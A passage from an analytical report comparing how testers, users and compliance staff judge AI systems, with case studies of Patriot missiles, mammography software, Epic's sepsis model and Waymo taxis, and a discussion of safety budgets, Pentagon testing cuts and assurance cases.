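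Practitioners also rated most values as slightly less important than the public did. They rated accountability 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the example from a bank's loan software to a film recommender lowered the rating by 0.18, so the application mattered more than the group. Jakesch and colleagues attribute about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings to the small numbers of women and Black people among them, rather than to their work.

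The survey whose respondents most closely match the three groups is about transparency rather than trust. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy or advise on it for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy when they used AI tools. But only 28% of users said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

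Smith and colleagues also subtracted the availability of each of 13 features, such as source citations and independent audits, from that feature's importance. The average gap was about 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and under 20 for builders. The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because the calculation subtracts a percentage of people from an average rating. The order of the groups is more informative, and it matches the groups' answers to the simpler question.

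The features people wanted also depended on the task. When builders chose between AI models instead of judging an output, the share who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. But policymakers who judged a chatbot's answer about AI policy wanted much the same features as they did for a trivial question. Smith and colleagues suspect that the task didn't put the policymakers in a regulator's position.

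These studies give more support for distinguishing three kinds of decision than three kinds of people. A tester who has to buy a tool may well ask for audits, and a lawyer who uses a chatbot may want its sources. The groups studied match testers, users and compliance staff only roughly, because most builders aren't testers, and policymakers help write the rules that compliance staff apply. None of the studies compared people's judgements with how well a particular system worked, so they can't show which group was right.

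### Eight possible results

If each measure gives a pass or a fail, a system can get any of eight combinations of results. In this table, users pass a system if they accept and use it, and compliance staff pass it if whoever had to approve it did so and has no unresolved doubts.

| Tests | Users | Compliance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Patriot missiles before the 2003 Iraq war; early computer-aided mammography |
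| Pass | Pass | Fail | Waymo's taxis in November 2026, going by people who have ridden in one |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Typical: an approved tool that works well but takes too long to open |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Waymo's taxis in November 2026, going by people who have never ridden in one |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | A sepsis alarm in American hospitals, going by an outside test in 2021 |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Typical: a poor chatbot that staff use at work against the rules |
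| Fail | Fail | Pass | Typical: bad software that an organisation approves and nobody uses |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Typical: a prototype that never leaves the laboratory |

The taxis appear twice because different users judge them differently. They fail on compliance only in that a regulator doubts whether the company has fixed a fault, and they are still operating.

Patriot, mammography and the sepsis alarm are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often the measures disagree. Inquiries and journal articles seldom cover systems that pass all three measures and work well, or prototypes that fail all three. The three cases can still show how a measure misses a fault and whether another group could have found it.

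### Patriot missiles

The Army had tested the Patriot missile system, approved it and trained crews to trust it before Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. All three measures agreed, but they overstated how safe the system was for friendly aircraft.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower, given what Iraq was known to have. The software could therefore have passed a test of whether it followed its criteria. To find the problem, testers would have had to check whether the criteria suited airspace full of friendly aircraft.

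In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises before the war. The board was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support to fix it. So part of the failure was that poor results in training didn't lead to repairs.

A survey of the crews' trust would have made things worse, because a high score would have looked like good news. Watching the crews might have helped. Testers could have slipped mislabeled friendly aircraft into an exercise and counted how often a crew stopped the engagement. Compliance staff could have asked who had accepted the risk of poor identification, and on what grounds. That would have given a named person a reason to get the equipment repaired.

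### Computer-aided mammography

Tate uses computer-aided mammography as an example of a system that did better in experiments than in clinics. These programs mark suspicious spots on a breast X-ray so that a radiologist will look at them again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first one in 1998.

Early studies were encouraging. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) tried the software on old X-rays of women who were later diagnosed with cancer. It marked 77% of the missed cancers that a panel thought radiologists should have followed up. Freer and Ulissey (2001) used it on X-rays of 12,860 women at one breast centre. The radiologists recorded their own reading of each X-ray, then looked at the software's marks and could add to their findings. They detected 41 cancers before seeing the marks and 49 after.

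Results in ordinary practice were different. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 centres, seven of which had started using the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women who correctly got the all-clear fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found per thousand X-rays hardly changed. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 X-rays that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 they read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand in both groups.

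By then the software had long since passed the other two measures. The FDA had approved it, and by 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of screening X-rays in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Medicare also paid extra for its use, so a hospital could have bought the software to earn the fee, and its usage figures would have looked the same whether or not its radiologists trusted it.

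The early tests measured whether the software could find cancers and whether it could add to a careful reading. In a busy clinic, a radiologist may look less carefully because the software will look too, or may dismiss an unmarked spot that would otherwise have worried them. Checking whether radiologists began to overlook cancers that the software hadn't marked would have measured reliance and could have revealed this. Lehman and colleagues found a hint of it in 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software. Detection was worse when they used it.

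Newer AI has passed a much better test. Unlike the approval studies of the 1990s, the MASAI trial in Sweden measured radiologists and software together in normal screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI, which marked suspicious areas and determined whether one radiologist or two should read the X-ray. In the 2025 results, radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, with little difference in false alarms.

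### A sepsis alarm

The sepsis alarm resembles the invented hospital's tool. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, built a model that predicts it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without having to wait for FDA clearance.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured how often the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to a patient without it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues found 63%.

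| Stays in Michigan | Number |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Score high enough for an alarm | 6,971 |
| Correct alarms | 843 |
| Sepsis without an alarm | 1,709 |

At this setting the model caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. The invented tool is far better, at 80% and 20%. Many of the model's correct alarms would also have been unnecessary, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 were for patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

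Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied partly on when doctors began treatment, and the model used doctors' orders as inputs, so a model can score well on such a test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. In a later study from Michigan, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had started to act.

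Ward staff would have noticed the false alarms, of which there would have been more than 6,000 in Michigan, but not the patients the model missed, because it raised no alert for them. Compliance staff might have done better with a simple rule that somebody other than the vendor must test a model before the hospital relies on it. Epic's figures would have satisfied a rule that required only a test report.

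Epic's model may still have been useful in some settings. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 patients in an emergency department in Cleveland, where doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts for about half of the patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A hospital that looked only at the 63% would have rejected a model that helped in Cleveland. But the trial covered one department, with pharmacists ready to respond, so it doesn't show that the model helps everywhere.

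In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data. In 2024 the FDA authorised an AI tool for sepsis for the first time, one made by a different company.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis show the present situation better, because there is recent public evidence on all three measures. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58).

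The distance is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation about deaths. But Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the cars kill fewer people.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body that insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion about crashes in general. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

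The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade magazine, explains that they counted only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. Of the crashes they counted, 64 occurred in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. For Waymo's cars to be no better than human drivers, the true number would have to be about 200. The researchers may have misjudged some crashes, but probably not enough to account for that difference.

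These results cover only Waymo. Carrier Management notes that IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because their mileage wasn't available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that other studies of crash rates have the same limitation. A company that doesn't release its mileage can't be tested this way, so passengers can't assume that its cars would pass.

Public opinion is much less favourable. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report a survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026. About 25% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car. The figure was 72% among people who had ridden in one and 21% among those who hadn't. A good ride may have reassured people, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to book one.

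Only 7% of adults had ridden in a self-driving car, so the 25% mostly reflects how people imagine a ride. Their views still matter because they share the road with these cars, and only 22% of adults were comfortable walking or cycling near one. Public confidence also hasn't followed the crash record. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated taxis over that period.

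Meanwhile, regulators were worried about how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the national road safety regulator, its cars sometimes stopped or slowed down for a bus and then set off again too early. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

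Waymo updated its software and in December 2025 announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Every affected car already had the update, so the recall could have looked complete on paper. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had been adequate.

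The crash figures couldn't have revealed this fault, because Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the car. A car that drives past a stopped bus without hitting a child adds crash-free miles to the record. A survey of riders' comfort wouldn't have revealed the fault either. The schools that recorded the violations don't belong to any of the three groups. They resemble the decision subjects in Vereschak and colleagues' interviews because the system affects them but they don't operate it.

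The 25 recorded violations don't show whether Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses more or less often than human drivers do for each stopped bus they meet. Human drivers do it tens of millions of times a year, by one American estimate. The regulator can act on a defect without that comparison, but a city would need it to know whether its children would be safer with the taxis.

One event can also mean different things to testers and regulators. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The company reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In the crash statistics, such an event adds one to a low total. By June, Waymo had counted 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, and it estimated that human drivers would have had about 93. The investigators want to know whether the car should have driven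 differently outside a school in the morning, and they can't learn that from the ratio of 7 to 93.

Two other recalls in 2026 concerned uncommon conditions. In one, NHTSA warned that the cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. In the other, it said they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. An average over millions of ordinary miles is a poor measure of either risk. In both cases, Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

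Austin's school district had similarly asked that the taxis stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils. Someone who fully accepts the crash figures could still support that request. In the same way, three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and people who have ridden in a self-driving car want this about as much as people who haven't.

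## Which group's criteria get the money when the safety budget is limited?

An organisation that checks an AI system against the criteria of testers, users and compliance staff may end up with three lists of faults and only enough money to fix one or two of the faults. The lists are hard to rank, partly because spending affects results on each group's criteria differently.

A system usually can't be used until it meets its legal requirements, and once it complies with one, more spending on that requirement adds little. A second event log, for example, wouldn't make the hospital's alarm tool any more lawful. Testing and user support usually bring gradual gains that shrink as spending rises. Nurses learn what an alarm means in their first training session and much less in their fifth. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate ten times lower have to pay for about ten times as many trials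 without a failure.

The groups don't match these two patterns perfectly. A pass mark of 75% is also a gate if the hospital refuses to buy anything that scores below it. Some legal duties are so vague that a company can't tell when it has met them, and it may keep paying lawyers and auditors long after it complies.

### Spending $600,000 at the hospital

Suppose the invented hospital has $600,000 to spend on its alarm tool and receives three proposals, each costing $300,000:

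- The testers want to retrain and retest the tool, so that it raises an alarm for 425 of the 500 patients who deteriorate instead of 400.
- The nurses and doctors want better alarm design and staff training, which would increase the share of correct alarms that staff act on from 60% to 75%.
- The compliance staff want the missing event log. It helps no patient directly, but without it the tool may not run.

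The number of deteriorating patients whom the hospital helps through the tool is

$$H = G \times A \times r$$

where $G$ is 1 if the hospital may use the tool and 0 if it may not, $A$ is the number of correct alarms, and $r$ is the share of them that staff act on. With the log and neither improvement, $H$ is 1 × 400 × 0.60, or 240.

| What the hospital buys | Correct alarms | Share acted on | Patients helped on paper | Patients helped in use |
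|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and staff training | 400 | 75% | 300 | 300 |
| Log and retraining | 425 | 60% | 255 | 255 |
| Retraining and staff training | 425 | 75% | 319 | 0 |

The pair of improvements looks best only if we ignore whether the tool is allowed to run. Once the hospital has paid for the log, training staff helps 60 more patients at $5,000 per additional patient, while retraining the tool helps 15 more at $20,000 each. Staff training helps more because it increases $r$ by a quarter, whereas retraining increases $A$ by only a sixteenth. A perfect tool that raised an alarm for all 500 patients would help only 300 if staff still acted on 60% of its alarms.

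### When the choice changes

Staff training can fall well short of expectations and still be the better purchase. If it achieved only a quarter of the hoped-for improvement, raising the response rate to correct alarms to 63.75%, it would help 255 patients, the same number as retraining.

But the effect of training nurses wears off as they leave and old habits return. Suppose 500 patients deteriorate every year, and nurses' response rate falls steadily from 75% back to 60% during the first year. Training then helps 270 patients in the first year and 240 in the second. Retraining the model helps 255 a year, so both options have helped 510 patients after two years, and retraining the model moves ahead in the third year if the model's performance holds up.

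The choice also depends on whom the hospital most wants to help. In the trial, the tool missed 28 of the 100 deteriorating patients with darker skin. Suppose retraining fixed the problem with the oxygen readings, and all 25 new alarms were for these patients. Retraining would then help 15 more patients with darker skin, while staff training would help about 11 more. A hospital that mainly wants to close the gap should retrain the tool, even though staff training helps four times as many people overall.

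The log's priority depends on how firm the requirement for it is. Until August 2028 only the hospital itself requires the log, and its managers could suspend that rule. If nobody stopped the tool, funding both improvements without the log would help 19 more patients than funding the log and staff training. That advantage disappears if there is more than about a 6% chance that somebody shuts the tool down from the start. After August 2028 the hospital would be relying on not getting caught, and few hospital lawyers would accept that risk, however small.

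The managers should also ask why they are paying for the log, since the AI Act makes logging the vendor's job. If the vendor added it for free, the hospital could afford both improvements and help 319 patients.

### What compliance and testing cost

Most published figures for the cost of complying with the AI Act are estimates made before the law existed. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led a study of the costs for the European Commission. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Over five years that comes to €550,000 to €687,000. A start-up with a single hiring tool has to recover all of this from one product, while a large vendor can spread it over many.

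CEPS published these figures to correct another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, which had warned that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The Center had taken CEPS's estimate that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system and apparently applied it to all investment in AI. CEPS assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk. If those systems received 10% of the investment, the extra cost would be 1.7% of the total, and even that would be too high, because the 17% is for companies that don't yet meet any of the requirements.

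Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, defended his approach in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). His figure included the cost of a quality management system, which Commission staff had left out because they thought most companies making AI systems already had one. CEPS has the stronger argument about the €30 billion, but nobody can check either side's assumptions against companies' actual bills until the high-risk duties apply. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) advises companies to start now anyway, since auditing existing systems and preparing documentation take time.

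For general-purpose models, compliance appears to cost little compared with development. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model, under the strictest rules then being considered. The Future Society was arguing for strict rules, though it describes its assumptions as very conservative. Even at these rates, compliance could use up much of a safety budget. If a company spends $1 billion on a model and $20 million on its safety, compliance at 0.5% of the investment would cost $5 million, which is a quarter of the safety budget if the money comes from there.

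Audits and tests vary in price even more. Singh, in *The Orphan Line Item*, puts an outside conformity assessment at €50,000 to €150,000 per system, plus 20% to 40% of the initial cost each year, but this is one commentator's figure and only a rough guide. Automated tests can be much cheaper. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues ran AI agents through 21,730 attempts at benchmark tasks for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. At that price, the 2,995 clean trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $5,500. If each trial needed ten minutes of a nurse's time, they would take about 500 hours of nursing. A manager with a fixed budget will be tempted to run the automated tests and skip the ones with nurses, although the nurses determine $r$.

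### Safety work and the safety of work

Much of what organisations buy in the name of safety may not be meant to prevent injuries. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work, activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, and that although it may prevent injuries, organisations often do it for other reasons.

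They divide safety work into four kinds. The definitions here follow *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post whose author argues that safety is about helping people tackle risk, not any of these four things. The hospital examples are invented.

| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirming that people value safety and have achieved it | A director's speech about safe AI |
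| Demonstrated | Proving safety to outsiders | A test report for the regulator |
| Administrative | Setting and following rules | A form that a manager signs before each update |
| Physical | Changing the work environment | An alarm that nurses can hear and understand |

Any of the three groups can do safety work that leaves patients no safer. Testers can run a benchmark because the vendor wants a number for its brochure, and a trust survey can exist mainly so that managers can say they consulted the staff. Keeping an event log is administrative work, but it could also make patients safer if somebody reads the log and finds out which alarms the nurses ignore. A hospital that pays for the log but not for someone to read it gets little more than permission to run the tool.

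Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied what safety professionals do at work. These professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and found it hard to make physical changes within their organisations. They often couldn't explain what a task was supposed to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, those aims took priority. This suggests that paperwork accumulates because a safety officer can write a procedure alone but needs a manager's agreement to change how people work.

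### Do institutions favour what is easy to measure?

Plummer similarly thinks that when definitions of trust compete, the Pentagon bureaucracy favours whatever is "easiest to measure and defend" in a program review. His evidence is a few types of earlier equipment, such as radios that passed every laboratory test but overheated in the field. The ethnography gives him some support, and so does *From Reliability to Fit*. This US Army War College article points out that it is easy to measure whether commanders decide faster but hard to measure whether they decide better.

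Testing and compliance offices are both short of people, though they should be doing well if their measures are the easiest to defend, as Plummer believes.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the operational testing of weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts, and that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of the dropped programs had finished testing and others no longer existed.

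The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and had to oversee some programs outside their expertise. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify any such weapon, but it finished its audit about a year after the cuts, and these faults can take longer to appear. Former officials in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) were less worried. They expected the quality of the office's second opinions to suffer but thought safety might not.

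The Pentagon's responsible-AI staff, whose work is closer to compliance, have also struggled. By February 2026 they had filled three of their ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

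Hegseth defends speed as a form of safety. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. This is a serious argument, because soldiers can also die while waiting for equipment that would have protected them. But somebody has to estimate both risks to know whether the exchange is worthwhile. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Warren's office asked what analysis supported the cuts and the $300 million a year they were supposed to save. The letter comes from critics of the policy, but GAO told them that the department had provided no justification by May 2026.

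Hegseth's 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) bases future funding mainly on how much people use AI systems and how much the systems affect missions. It requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy and lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove.

Plummer seems to be right that institutions like easy measures but wrong about which group benefits. Counting log-ins is easier than running a field trial or checking a risk register, so a department in a hurry can neglect both testers and compliance staff. Mission impact would be a much better measure but is much harder to work out. This evidence comes from one department under one administration, and a hospital regulator might well behave as Plummer expects.

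Legal status explains the Pentagon's choices better than ease of measurement does. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered the testing office to drop any function the law didn't require. Under the AI strategy, a "Barrier Removal Board" may also waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Legally required work is protected from these instructions, at least on paper, while work that only improves a system has to compete for funding.

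Gates also give people a reason to look for ways around them. Staff at the Pentagon's testing office worry that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. The route has about 110 active programs. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of them, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more.

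### Plummer's three remedies

Plummer wants users to have a gate of their own, and proposes three changes:

1. A single arbiter of trust. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would report directly to the secretary of defense, settle disputes between the technical, legal and operational definitions, and hold back systems that operators don't have confidence in.
2. A mandatory assessment of operators' trust. Congress would require it before an AI system enters production or operational use, with earlier rounds during development.
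3. Trials led by operators. Military units would get the money and freedom to try AI systems in the field, adapt them and give feedback directly to vendors.

The best argument for this is the hospital's formula, in which $H$ is zero whenever $r$ is zero, however accurate the tool and however complete its file. Operators also know things a laboratory can't easily reproduce, such as how a screen looks at night after 20 hours without sleep. And somebody needs to settle disputes, because otherwise each office can insist on its own requirement and leave the others to pay for it.

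It isn't clear how much power Plummer wants the assessment to have. He calls operators' trust the "decisive standard", and his arbiter could stop a program for lack of it. But he also wants the assessment weighed against other criteria, such as cybersecurity and operational testing, which means they could outweigh it. If they couldn't, a system with a serious security hole might go ahead because soldiers like it, unless testers and compliance staff kept their own power to block it.

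He may also have misjudged what is slowing adoption. CNAS (2026) blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as a case study. Giving operators a gate would add another step, even if a useful one.

### The case against letting users decide

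Users can trust a system too much, as the Patriot crews did. Language models may make this worse because they write fluently. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks warns that operators may defer too readily to a recommendation that comes with precise coordinates and a ranked list of targets. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that tools based on these models can also weaken users' thinking. If so, the users whose confidence decides the matter may become worse judges the longer they use the system.

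Each user also sees few of a system's rare failures. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, and 30 operators have each used it 200 times. Each operator has an 82% chance of never having seen it fail, so on average about 25 of the 30 would have had no trouble, even though the group would have had six dangerous failures. An assessment of their trust would mostly collect sincere praise for a system that might be far too dangerous. Someone has to pool the operators' experience, which requires an event log and a person to read it.

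The harm often falls on people other than the system's users. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that AI errors could cause armed forces to mistake civilians for targets, even with people checking the output. Questionnaires about operators' trust leave those civilians out. In the hospital, when a nurse ignores a correct alarm, the patient is harmed.

Measurement is another difficulty. Patton found that stated trust barely predicts reliance, so a gate based on survey scores would be a poor guide to how soldiers will behave. Soldiers could also answer less honestly once a contract depended on their scores. For example, a sergeant may not want to block a system that their commander has spent a year promoting.

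Users' over-trust is dangerous when their approval can override a failed test, but much less so when they can only reject a tool. A hospital could let its nurses reject a tool that passed its tests, but not adopt one that failed. It would sometimes lose a good tool that way, though it might not have gained much from a tool its nurses refused to use.

Testing can also help a system earn users' trust. The War on the Rocks article argues that if nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators will learn not to trust it and will work around it. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), stresses that operational tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat. The office that Hegseth cut was therefore already asking something close to Plummer's question.

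### What the Pentagon and Congress have done since

Plummer published his proposals in November 2025. Six weeks later Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, testing, ethical principles and security. These are the criteria of testers and compliance staff. Operators' trust isn't on the list, although the team may add other criteria.

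| Plummer's remedy | What the law and policy provide |
|---|---|
| A single arbiter who reports to the secretary | The AI officer leads the new team but reports to a more junior official than before |
| A mandatory assessment of operators' trust | None in section 1533 |
| Trials led by operators | Continuous field experiments, with usage and mission impact as the main basis for funding |

The AI officer used to report to the deputy secretary. In 2025 the department moved the office under its research and engineering chief, which takes it further from the position Plummer wants. A senior official in the office told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change helps the office move faster. But the change also puts the proposed arbiter inside the organisation that Plummer expects to define trust as technical assurance.

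Plummer's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was pleased with the law anyway. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, it lists section 1533 among its successes and takes some credit for the section's survival in the final negotiations.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress set no performance thresholds in the section, leaving others to decide them. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. But Hegseth's strategy calls for new models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, so soldiers could use several generations of models before anyone assesses them under the framework. The assessments are compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer.

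Hegseth's strategy comes closest to Plummer's third remedy. It calls for giving operators AI, collecting their feedback within days and updating quickly. But Hegseth also threatens to review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. This gives units a financial reason to use the systems, as American hospitals once had with mammography software, so high usage won't show whether soldiers trust the systems.

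Operators' trust was part of official policy long before this. DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* lists "warfighter trust" as one of the six principles in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. That plan has 29 unfinished efforts, so including a principle in it did not secure the people or money to carry it out.

Congress is considering stronger checks on autonomous weapons. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version of the 2027 defence act and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Senate committee's draft would write the Pentagon's existing reviews of autonomous weapons into law and set criteria for testing them. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could reveal rare failures that individual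 operators don't see. The House version includes a program for reporting AI incidents, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

The Senate draft would also make the operational testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts. But Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The 2026 act already requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. If the cut goes through and the new duty becomes law, the office will have to delay weapons, check them less thoroughly or drop other work.

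## Can one body of evidence convince all three groups?

A hospital pays for tests, training and record-keeping from the same budget, so it could save money if the same evidence convinced testers, users and compliance staff. Engineers usually organise such evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, they often call the argument a safety case.

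The international standard for these documents, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as an auditable document that gives a "convincing and sound argument" for a claim, based on tangible evidence and made for a given context. In logic, a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that must follow from them. Arguments about hospital wards rarely meet that definition, so under the standard a case should also include how much confidence it justifies.

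### Building the case

The Department of Defense sets out a method in its guidebook on autonomous systems. The guidebook doesn't cover software that only advises people, so the hospital would be borrowing the method for its alarm tool:

1. Make a top claim, such as "version 4 of the tool is trustworthy enough for our adult general wards".
2. Break it into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. One might be that the tool raises an alarm for at least 75% of the patients who deteriorate.
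3. Explain why the evidence would support each sub-claim. For example, the patients in the trial resemble the ones the hospital will treat next year.
4. Gather the evidence, from tests, simulations, design documents or mathematical proofs.
5. Look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Perhaps the vendor adjusted the tool using the trial's own patient records.
6. Answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt, and revise the case as the system changes.

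The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard lists three sources of doubt. The evidence may be unreliable, for instance if nurses recorded some deteriorations late. The context may be wrong, for example if the trial took place on the best-staffed wards. Or the conclusion may not follow from the evidence. This third source of doubt is the biggest at the hospital, because an alarm helps a patient only if somebody responds to it.

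Confidence in the whole case is hard to calculate. Suppose the case rests on five sub-claims, and the hospital is 95% sure of each. It can be only about 77% sure that all five are true if the doubts are independent, but 95% sure if one mistake would undermine all five. The Department of Defense lists this calculation among the method's difficulties, along with the time and money that a thorough case takes.

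### Each audience needs its own argument

Tate recommends assurance cases because they make people specify whose trust they want. He would have an organisation list its audiences and write down the claim, argument, evidence and required level of confidence for each, instead of talking about trust and transparency in general. Testers then know what to produce and can plan tests that support several arguments at once.

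The arguments differ because the audiences want different things. In Tate's account, a vendor needs to know that a product will make money without too much legal risk, and a buyer needs to know that it is safe and worth the price. Regulators want it to comply with the law, and the public wants to be sure that it won't harm people who never bought it. A safety regulator may also need more confidence than the manufacturer, because the regulator tolerates less risk of injury.

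Evidence that persuades one audience may not matter to another. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, which regulators had grounded after two crashes, it publicised that the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate points out that their presence was irrelevant to regulators but might well have reassured passengers.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard supports Tate's main point that a case for developers may differ from a case for regulators, even for the same system. But Tate's paper is a conceptual argument, and he gives no example of an organisation that saved money by planning its evidence this way.

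### One trial, three claims

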